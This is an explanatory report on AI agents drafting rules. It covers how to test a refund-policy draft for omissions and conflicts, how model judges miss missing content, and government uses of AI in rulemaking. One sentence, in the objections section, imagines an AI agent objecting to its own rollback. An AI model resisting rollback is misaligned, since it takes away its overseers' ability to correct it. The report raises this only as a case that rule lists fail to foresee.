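Several agents may also help when there is too much material for one model to handle well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh the extra mistakes a model makes as its context fills up against the information lost when it passes work to a fresh agent. In their illustration, an agent checking a ledger has about a 1 percent chance of error on the first transaction and 19 percent on the hundredth. If each handoff adds a 2 percent risk, handing over is worthwhile on a long ledger but not on a short one. They also measured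 the two effects separately in a real model on such a task. They predicted from these measurements that splitting the work would help beyond ten steps, and it did at 20, 50 and 100.

A two-page refund policy is unlikely to reach that point, but checking it against hundreds of contracts might. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) argues for separate reading, extracting and drafting roles for documents such as tender responses, where the writer must answer every obligation in a scattered set of files. The agents in these roles divide the work and don't need to debate.

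Exploration is another job that several agents can share. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 agents recreate programs whose code they couldn't see. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. In the most cost-effective setup, several agents investigated how the program behaved while a lead agent wrote and checked all the code. This setup did as well as sharing every stage, at half the cost. When the investigators ran on a cheaper model, the team kept 47.5 percent of the gain for 13.9 percent of the extra cost. Letting the cheaper model write code made the team worse than a single agent.

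The advantage depended on the agents having something to discover. On a second benchmark, which gave them an outline of the program in advance, help with writing was more useful than help with planning.

A group drafting rules for a new situation also has to discover what the document must cover. The retailer could have several cheap agents separately look for situations the refund policy must address, then have one strong model write the policy from all their findings. This would keep the main benefit of a group, more chances to notice something, while avoiding most of the steps at which a discussion loses rules. The coding results make this design promising, but they come from programs that researchers could check with automatic tests.

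## How can a draft be tested before anyone relies on it?

Suppose the retailer has a finished refund policy that every agent voted for. It can test the policy in six steps, each of which can find a defect the others would probably miss.

1. Before the discussion, write down every rule the policy must contain and mark the critical ones.
2. Map each required rule to a clause. In this draft, no clause lets a customer appeal.
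3. Check that each clause makes clear who must act, when, who decides doubtful cases and what follows a breach. "A reasonable limit" fails this check.
4. Look for conflicts. One clause requires payment within two days of a request, and another forbids payment until the returned goods arrive.
5. Run hard cases. A customer has closed the card they paid with, but the policy allows refunds only to that card.
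6. Compare the text with what the group agreed. The agents settled on 30 days for returns, but the draft gives customers 14.

### Writing the list

The list should come from the sources of the requirements, such as the brief, the law and past complaints. Another company's policy is a poor substitute because it may have its own gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in medical notes that clinicians had written as model answers. All 98 notes audited had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript.

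A rule is critical if the retailer should not use the policy without it, however good the rest is. Whoever marks the critical rules needs written criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more than chance (kappa 0.18). Two models with a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66, but they were a different pair and graded different details.

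Each entry should also include any details the law specifies. For example, "Keep records" is too vague if the law sets a minimum period for keeping them. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) checked 100 shopping websites for four items that Saudi Arabia's data-protection law requires in a privacy policy. Only 31 percent covered all four, and many policies that covered an item left out required details.

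### A draft that scores 83 percent

The retailer's list has twelve required rules, four of them critical. The table shows how the draft does.

| Required rule | Critical? | In the draft? | Operable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record of each decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Way to appeal | Yes | No | – |
| Power to suspend a faulty agent | Yes | No | – |
| Return of goods | No | Yes | Yes |
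| Proof of purchase | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method of payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Return postage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected fraud | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons for refusals | No | Yes | No |
| Review of the policy | No | Yes | No |

The clause on records passes the third step: "When the refund agent approves or refuses a request, it enters the reasons in the log. The compliance officer checks the log weekly, settles any doubt about an entry and reopens decisions that lack one." The clause on review, "This policy will be reviewed regularly", assigns the review to nobody and sets no date. An incomplete clause can still pass if another clause supplies the missing part, and the checker should note where.

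The draft contains 10 of the 12 required rules, so its coverage is 83 percent. Coverage is high because all eight ordinary rules are there, but two of the four critical rules are missing. Only 6 of the 10 rules are operable, so the retailer has working rules for half of the 12 it needs. Only one critical rule, the one on records, is both present and operable.

Even if each critical rule counted double, the draft would still score 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. A better standard is to reject any draft that lacks a working version of a critical rule, and to use the percentage only to compare drafts that pass. Narayanan and Singh similarly graded a contract clause by its worst score.

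### Do models notice what is missing?

The retailer could skip the list and ask a model whether anything important is missing. Research on omissions suggests that this would work badly.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and reports few others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6 out of 100 across poems, number sequences and code changes, and no model scored above 40 on code changes. Finding inserted lines was much easier. All three models tested on that task scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

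Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. When they put a marker in each gap, scores rose by an average of 35.7 percent. Newer models probably do better on this task, and an ordinary program can do it by comparing the two texts line by line. But a policy reviewer has no complete version to compare the draft with.

The medical study is closer to that situation. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in an AI-written consultation note, then had model judges compare the note with the consultation transcript. They checked how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version. Guessing would give 50 percent.

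| Judge's task | Result across eight judge designs |
|---|---|
| Score a note with an added or altered fact below the intact note | 79–94% of pairs |
| Score a note with a missing fact below the intact note | 50–63% of pairs |

In practice, a judge sees only one version. The best of the eight designs that kept false alarms to 10 percent or less flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of complete notes. This difference could be due to chance.

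Detection improved a lot when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but this method still missed most omissions. One version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. Another version, which did both steps in a single call, flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

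The eight designs ran without a reasoning mode, which probably made their results worse than they could have been. The single-call method performed much better when the researchers let the model reason. A judge from a second model family also flagged about 20 percent of the notes that had omissions, with few false alarms, but it too was worse at detecting omissions than additions.

Passing mentions caused particular trouble. When a missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note, even the best of the eight designs did little better than guessing. The refund policy could cause the same mistake. A sentence such as "agents keep records in case a customer appeals" suggests that customers can appeal, although no clause gives them a way to.

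A reviewer can find omissions more easily with a specific list of what might be missing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* by deleting part of the logic from 15 correct code changes. GPT-4.1 caught 53 percent of the omissions without a hint about what might be missing, and all of them with one. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 7 to 100 percent.

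But the suggestions have to be right. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 unchecked notes about possible gaps in real code changes, it caught 91 percent of the defective changes but also rejected 86 percent of the acceptable ones. A list of every desirable feature could likewise make every draft fail.

### Judges that reward the wrong things

Guo and colleagues also summarise known biases of model judges, which can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. In hard cases, these judges barely beat chance at judging correctness. A long, fluent policy could therefore score well even if it gives people no way to appeal.

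The scoring instructions can cause the same problem. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, a structured evaluation found such harm in 551 responses, but the main model judge gave 477 of them a harm score of zero. Doctors who used the judge's rubric mostly agreed with the judge, so much of the error came from the rubric, which capped the harm score for any answer that gave the user at least one concrete step. *IatroBench* recommends scoring answers against a checklist of critical actions instead.

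The retailer can therefore ask a judge twelve separate questions, one per required rule, and should avoid asking how good the policy is overall. If the judge has to quote the clause that supplies each rule, a person can check the quotations quickly.

This method has worked well where the list comes from the law. *LADFA* (2026) describes an earlier AI assistant that checked 24 privacy policies for completeness under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and found 45 of the 47 gaps.

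### When a second checker helps

Suppose a checker has a 70 percent chance of noticing each missing rule, and noticing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing another. The checker then has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of catching both critical gaps in the refund draft.

If two checkers work independently and each has a 0.3 probability of missing a given gap, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Together they catch each gap with probability 0.91, and they catch the two gaps with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83 percent.

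Two copies of one model are not independent. If the second copy misses everything the first one missed, the chance stays at 49 percent. If it misses 80 percent of what the first one missed, the chance rises only to about 58 percent. In the medical study, repeated runs of a judge gave the same verdict on the same note 93 percent of the time. Running the most successful kind of judge eight times instead of once raised its success with omissions only from 59 to 63 percent of pairs.

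A probability of 0.7 may also be optimistic. Fox and colleagues' better method achieved 36.9 percent. At that rate, one checker would catch both gaps about 14 percent of the time, and two independent checkers would catch both about 36 percent of the time. Checking a short policy against twelve specific questions should be easier than the task Fox and colleagues tested, but no study has measured it. The retailer could pair a model with a lawyer, who is likely to make different mistakes. In another study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but found only a quarter to a third of either.

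### Finding clauses that conflict

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. For example, different return deadlines for online and shop purchases don't conflict unless a purchase can count as both. The refund draft's two payment clauses do conflict, because both apply when a parcel takes three days to arrive.

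The draft's ten rules form only 45 pairs, so a checker can go through them all. The number grows quickly, however, and 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. CLASH therefore works in two stages:

- It adds a sentence of context to each clause and searches for others that might contradict it. To help the search, a model invents an opposing rule for each clause, and CLASH looks for real clauses that resemble it.
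- A model then checks each suspicious pair along with the five clauses before and after each one, since an exception often comes right after the general rule.

CLASH reached F1 scores of 84 to 92 on two collections of workplace policies and one of confidentiality agreements. In comparable tests, models given whole documents at once scored no higher than 34. The second stage is essential because only 9 to 36 percent of the pairs that the first stage flagged, depending on the collection, were real contradictions.

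For the workplace policies, these scores measure success at finding contradictions that the researchers had written themselves. CLASH also found five real contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

The wording of a request can matter too. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompts. This is a single example with an old model, but it is a reason not to rely on one prompt.

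Checking rules in pairs also misses conflicts that involve three rules. Suppose a policy requires an answer within 24 hours, requires a person to approve any refund above $50, and has approvers work only on weekdays. Any two of these rules can be followed together, but all three can't be when a customer asks for an $80 refund on a Friday evening.

### Running hard cases

A hard case is a situation that the policy may not handle easily, such as that Friday request. The retailer can give the case and the draft to several different models and ask each one what should happen and which clause requires it. If their answers differ, the draft may be unclear.

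Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested model specs on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each response favoured either value.

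They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five had a problem in 1.1 percent of random cases, compared with 5.1 percent of cases where the models strongly disagreed. If models try very different answers and every one breaks a rule, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The researchers found direct contradictions in the Model Spec this way, and cases where it allowed very different answers without indicating which was better.

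The three models that judged compliance also interpreted the Model Spec differently. Any two agreed about 70 percent of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.42. Their disagreements helped identify unclear wording, but they also mean the compliance percentages depend on which models judged.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence about a draft than disagreement, because the models may all fill a gap with the same assumption. For example, they might all assume that a customer can "contact customer services" to appeal when the draft doesn't say how to appeal. Requiring each model to quote the clause that decides its answer reduces this risk.

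A model may also give a confident answer without mentioning a conflict. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), six models worked on tax cases. They usually declined to answer when a case left out a necessary fact. But when the stated facts contradicted each other, the strongest models calculated an answer anyway, even though they reported the conflict when asked to check the case. The study's contradictions were in facts rather than rules, but checking first makes sense for rules too. The retailer should ask whether the clauses conflict before asking what the agent should do.

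Hard cases are also good for checking a correction. Guo and colleagues kept an automatically generated software test only if the old code failed it, since a test the old code passes can't show that a change worked. The retailer can do the same with its closed-card case, which the old draft should fail and the new one should pass.

The hard part is producing good tests. When Guo and colleagues gave six reviewing models the results of official software tests, two of them judged all 122 code changes correctly. A system that relied on automatically generated tests and checks caught about three-quarters of the defective changes but also rejected about two-thirds of the acceptable ones.

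For rules that AI agents will follow, the retailer should also run a simulation, as Niranjani and colleagues did.

### Rules learned from cases

Agents can also use solved cases to write the rules. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty constitution and documents in which people have marked private information. One agent applies the current rules, and another studies its mistakes and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Two more agents write new rules and edit old ones. A change is kept only if it improves the score on the current batch of documents.

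The agents divide the work and don't deliberate. They produced nine rules on average. One was to mark the exact date of a personal event but not a general phrase like "on a day in June". The table shows F1 scores for the largest model tested, alongside two kinds of alternative.

| Documents | MAC | Best automatic prompt-writing method | Best ready-made privacy tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 57.3 |
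| Finance | 45.5 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Healthcare | 26.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

MAC did best in all three fields, though its healthcare rules performed poorly. Each test used only 16 documents, so the scores are uncertain. For the smallest model on finance documents, the paper reports 30.1 in one table and 13.8 and 17.4 in another, apparently for the same method.

Thareja and colleagues warn that the rules can only be as good as the score they optimise, and that a new rule may interfere with an old one. If the retailer used past refund requests marked "pay" or "refuse", MAC could learn when to pay, but nothing in those cases would lead it to add an appeal route, because an appeal route doesn't change the first decision. Learning from cases can therefore improve the rules for the decisions those cases cover, but the retailer would still need its list of required rules.

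### Comparing the text with what was agreed

In the last step, someone lists the group's decisions from the transcript before opening the draft, then checks the draft for each one. Fox and colleagues used the same order, because a person or model that reads the document first may look only for what is already there.

The checker should also trace each clause back to the discussion. This can reveal rules that the drafting agent added or numbers that it changed. In this example, only this step would show that the 14-day return period is wrong, because the period is clear, workable and legal. The other steps can find rules that the group agreed on but should have rejected.

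### Does the list make the discussion unnecessary?

One objection is that anyone who can list the required rules hardly needs the discussion. This is largely right for a routine refund policy, because a lawyer and a complaints manager could write the list and one strong model could draft the policy from it.

But a list mostly determines which subjects the policy must settle, not how to settle them. "Set a spending limit" leaves open whether the limit is $50 or $200, and who may change it. The South African negotiators fixed their principles in advance, but the Constitutional Assembly still had to debate the whole constitution.

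A second objection is that a list can't include what nobody foresaw. Testing the draft against hard cases only partly solves this, because somebody has to think of the cases. An author who never imagined an agent objecting to its own rollback would leave that case out of both the list and the tests.

Models can help test a draft, but one model's list is not enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 93 for judging which words fitted a stated rule and 67 for listing them all. With reasoning turned on, it scored 98 for both.

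Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write software tests, where no simple rule generates the full set of tests. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 65 to 86, while GPT-5.1 did not. The rules a policy needs are more like those tests, since no formula produces them either.

These results suggest collecting candidate rules from many sources, which can include the agents' discussion, and judging each rule separately. The agents can propose more requirements and difficult cases, but the retailer does not let them delete anything from the original list. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on a policy.

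The list can also require the policy to name a person who decides any case that no clause covers, and to give that person a deadline.

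## What follows for governments and companies that write rules with AI?

Government staff already draft rules with AI, but as far as the published accounts show, the cases below did not involve groups of agents deliberating. Usually one model writes a text or recommends a change, and officials check it. The research on group discussion therefore applies to these cases only indirectly. The research on summaries that drop facts and on reviewers who overlook missing rules is more relevant, because both problems can occur with a single model.

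### What public bodies have done

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

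Given a few keywords, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the rule itself. One person's memory of a quick demonstration is weak evidence about finished drafts, but employees understood that their job would be to proofread, and proofreading is a poor way to catch missing text. One employee also told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to CDO Magazine, the department's deputy secretary has since said publicly that AI is making its rulemaking faster.

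The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a more elaborate tool, SweetREX, in the summer of 2025. It came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body set up to cut costs. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of internal records, describes how it was meant to work:

1. The tool checks each section of the regulations against nine criteria, such as whether it has a clear basis in a statute, and recommends what to delete.
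2. Policy staff accept or reject each recommendation in a spreadsheet, and lawyers review their choices.
3. The tool drafts the proposed rule, and lawyers edit it.
4. After the public has commented, the tool groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments that they think belong in the final rule.
5. The tool drafts the final rule within minutes, and staff edit it.

Staff made the final decisions, but their instructions made deletion "the default case". A reviewer had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only one to justify deleting a section that the tool would keep. This gave busy reviewers a reason to accept deletions.

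Deleting one section can also break another. In an example from HUD's guide, deleting a section that defines a Director's role means another section has to name the Secretary instead. The guide left it to reviewers to find and correct such references.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the records don't show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, states that DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and that it reportedly used the tool to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

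In Congress, AI has made more work for the people who check drafts. In Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), eight current and former officials describe many error-ridden proposals from congressional offices and outside groups, which lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel have to repair. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* adds that fixing these bills now takes the office longer than writing them from scratch would. House rules don't forbid staff from using AI to write legislative material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

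South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, but had to withdraw all of it after the news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. The communications minister announced the withdrawal that month and made it official in June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which describes the references as AI hallucinations. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five such embarrassments for governments.

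Journalists can find made-up references by looking them up, but that check doesn't reveal a missing appeal route. The scandals that reach the news may therefore misrepresent what most often goes wrong when AI drafts a policy.

### What US law requires of a regulation

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and explain its final decision. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down. Repealing a rule generally requires the same procedure and typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

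An agency could have an excellent transcript and still fail these requirements.

| Requirement | What a polished transcript might contain | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | Agents cite the statute and agree that it allows the rule | A court may read the statute differently |
| A reasoned explanation | Every agent gives reasons and answers objections | Nobody considered an important alternative |
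| Answers to significant comments | A courteous reply to each objection in a summary | The summary left out a significant comment |
| No improper factors | Neutral, respectful language | A factor that Congress excluded influenced the choice |

Agreement among AI agents does not establish that a government agency has the authority to issue a rule. In *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case that FedScoop describes, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its powers, and may not defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

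In 1981, US regulators repealed a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to install mostly belts that people could detach, so the regulators doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in 1983 in *State Farm*, a well-known case on reasoned explanation, partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. A group of agents could make the same mistake after debating detachable belts for five rounds, even with high scores for justification and respect.

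AI summaries carry the most obvious risk when they cover comments on a proposed rule. Suppose a regulator proposes requiring online shops to pay refunds within three days and receives 10,000 comments. One small shop explains that its payment processor holds customers' money for seven days, so the shop can't comply.

Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. The Department of Transportation sorts comments by category and sentiment with what it calls agentic AI, though the term doesn't imply that several agents discuss the comments. Either kind of tool might record the shop only as an opponent. The summary might then mention that some commenters found the deadline too short, and the regulator might reply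 that it considered this concern and finds three days reasonable. That reply would be polite and relevant, but it wouldn't address the problem with payment processors.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency should not use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. Summaries of public comments may fail that test. Ascher suggests testing the tool on past rulemakings, or comparing its summaries with comments that staff independently consider significant. Checking a random sample of comments would be much weaker, because if only one comment in 10,000 makes a crucial point, a sample of 500 has a 5 percent chance of including it.

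Human practice has flaws too. According to another post on Notice & Comment, agencies often pay contractors to read and summarise comments, and have essentially finished many rules before they ask for comments. A contractor could also leave out the point about payment processors. A fair test of an AI summary would therefore compare what it loses with what a contractor's summary loses, but the reported cases don't include that comparison.

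Improper factors are even harder to detect. *FAR from the APA* argues that nobody can fully tell which factors a model weighed, so an agency could rely on a forbidden one without knowing it. It proposes that agencies buy AI through negotiated contracts, which could require suppliers to disclose how they trained a model. Disclosure would help somewhat, but a description of the training data can't show what influenced a particular rule.

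Courts can't see into officials' minds either and, as the post acknowledges, examine the agency's decision-making process instead. An agency is therefore in a stronger position if its officials work out the reasons for a rule before they see a model's recommendation, but the SweetREX procedure gave officials the recommendation first.

Some supporters of deregulation accept part of this. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* describes AI as well suited to finding duplicate rules and rules that depart from their statutes, but warns that a court could strike down a rule over even a minor, easily corrected error. Using a model to find sections for staff to review is less risky than letting it draft the rule, provided staff read the section and the statute themselves.

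### Time to check and records to check against

Ascher proposes that agencies generate no more AI text than their staff can properly review. That limit is falling at some agencies as they lose staff. By ProPublica's count, the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The official was speaking about AI in general, not the drafting of rules.

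DOGE's estimate of how much time AI would save looks unrealistic. In its presentation, which is among the records from HUD, DOGE estimated that lawyers would need an average of 10 hours per section of a regulation to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or 0.2 hours with AI. Ten hours allows at most 0.36 seconds per comment. Many comments may be copies of a form letter, but a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the review often took weeks even for rules the department wanted quickly. An agency that plans its staffing around these figures won't have enough people to find the comment about payment processors.

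Reviewers also need to see how staff used the model. Ascher recommends giving them the prompts along with the output, because models tend to produce answers that users want to hear. The prompt "Find the reasons why this section is unnecessary" can produce a different answer from "Is this section necessary?"

Agencies may not always keep those prompts. In August 2026, the National Archives issued guidance that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), the retention rules do not cover use for "personal convenience." A prompt that shapes a regulation hardly seems to fit that description, but an agency should settle the question before drafting starts. Without the prompts and intermediate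 summaries, nobody can check later whether the text matches what the staff decided.

In a separate post, Ascher suggests that members of the public submit comments asking agencies to disclose how they used AI to make a rule. The law may not require disclosure in every case, but an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to the request.

### How companies use public input

Companies that write rules for their own models don't have to invite public comments, but some have. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used an online platform called Polis, where they could vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They couldn't reply to one another, so this was closer to a poll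 than to a deliberation. Anthis and colleagues cite the project as a way to train models on the values of a particular population.

Many of the statements did not become separate rules, because the organisers merged similar ones and left out those that lacked broad agreement across the two opinion groups they had found. They reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between two possible responses, as the training method required. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

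Each step was reasonable, but each could also lose something important. Merging similar statements can erase an exception that appears in only one of them. Requiring agreement across groups removes the questions that divide people most. Users will still ask the model those questions, and its answers will then depend on other rules or the rest of its training.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. It changed the Spec in some of the places where the two differed and declined to make other changes. Starting from an existing text makes it easier to see what the public altered, but people who react to a draft may not notice what it lacks.

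Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, wrote most of the constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026. Colleagues contributed substantially, and outside experts and several Claude models commented on drafts. Anthropic did not assemble the constitution from public statements, and the public had no vote on it. Naming the authors does, however, make it clear who is responsible for the text.

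### Representatives, assistants or tools?

Researchers disagree about what role agents should have in writing rules. Anthis and colleagues see agents as a way to widen participation by amplifying human input, not replacing it. People have little time, and many policy questions are technical or depend on information that companies and governments can't readily share. An agent could speak for someone in many more discussions than that person could attend. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, however, most people still preferred to take part themselves.

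Whether this would improve a rule depends on what the agents contribute. The regulator learns something new if the small shop's agent submits the fact about its payment processor, but mostly just gets more text to read if 10,000 agents submit the same model's general views on refund deadlines.

Ricaud and Galushko see a group of agents as an "assistive" tool for human lawmakers. In their experiment, agents proposed a wide range of usable provisions but did not work out what effects new situations would have. These results suit agents to early drafting, when even an incomplete list of possible provisions is useful, but do not justify adopting their text unchanged.

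Flechtner sets the strictest limit. Models may support human reasoning, but people should not treat a group of agents as having reasoned its way to a conclusion that deserves weight of its own. Flechtner's test requires that the discussion be good, that participants' reasons fit their policy choices better afterward, and that their starting views differ. All three conditions are necessary to claim that the agents deliberated, but they are not enough to prove it.

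None of these positions would let agents make binding rules alone. They differ mainly over agents that stand in for people. Flechtner argues that some systems, including those that represent missing perspectives, produce conclusions that get more weight than the evidence justifies. Anthis and colleagues could answer that their agents first interview a real person, who can judge whether the result represents them.

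Both can be right if officials use the output for different purposes. An agent's message can be evidence of what the person it interviewed wants, especially if that person has approved it. Agreement among five such agents is much weaker evidence that the policy is sound. Flechtner's results come from models of late 2025, and better models might pass the test. But even a group of agents that passed would have no authority from Congress and could not be held accountable for a rule that failed.

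### Who owns the list and who signs?

The people who will have to defend the rules should write the list of requirements. In an agency, these are the lawyers who would argue for the regulation in court and the staff who know the subject. They should draft the list from the statute before anyone prompts a model, then add an entry for every significant argument in the comments. The small shop's comment would become "explain how a shop can pay within three days if its processor holds the money for seven". A general sentence about deadlines would not satisfy that entry.

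The form that reviewers fill in can also bias their decisions. HUD could have removed one source of bias from its spreadsheet by requiring equally detailed reasons for keeping a section and for deleting it.

The official who has the legal power to make the rule should sign it. Staff should give the official the list, showing which clause meets each entry, along with the objections that were rejected and any changes made since the lawyers last read the draft, so that the signature is more than a formality.

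The retailer can divide the work in a similar way. Its compliance officer could be responsible for the list, and its head of customer service could sign the refund policy. The head of customer service has the power to change the policy and will hear from customers who can't find out how to appeal. The retailer can keep a record of the agents' votes, but they can't replace either person's approval.
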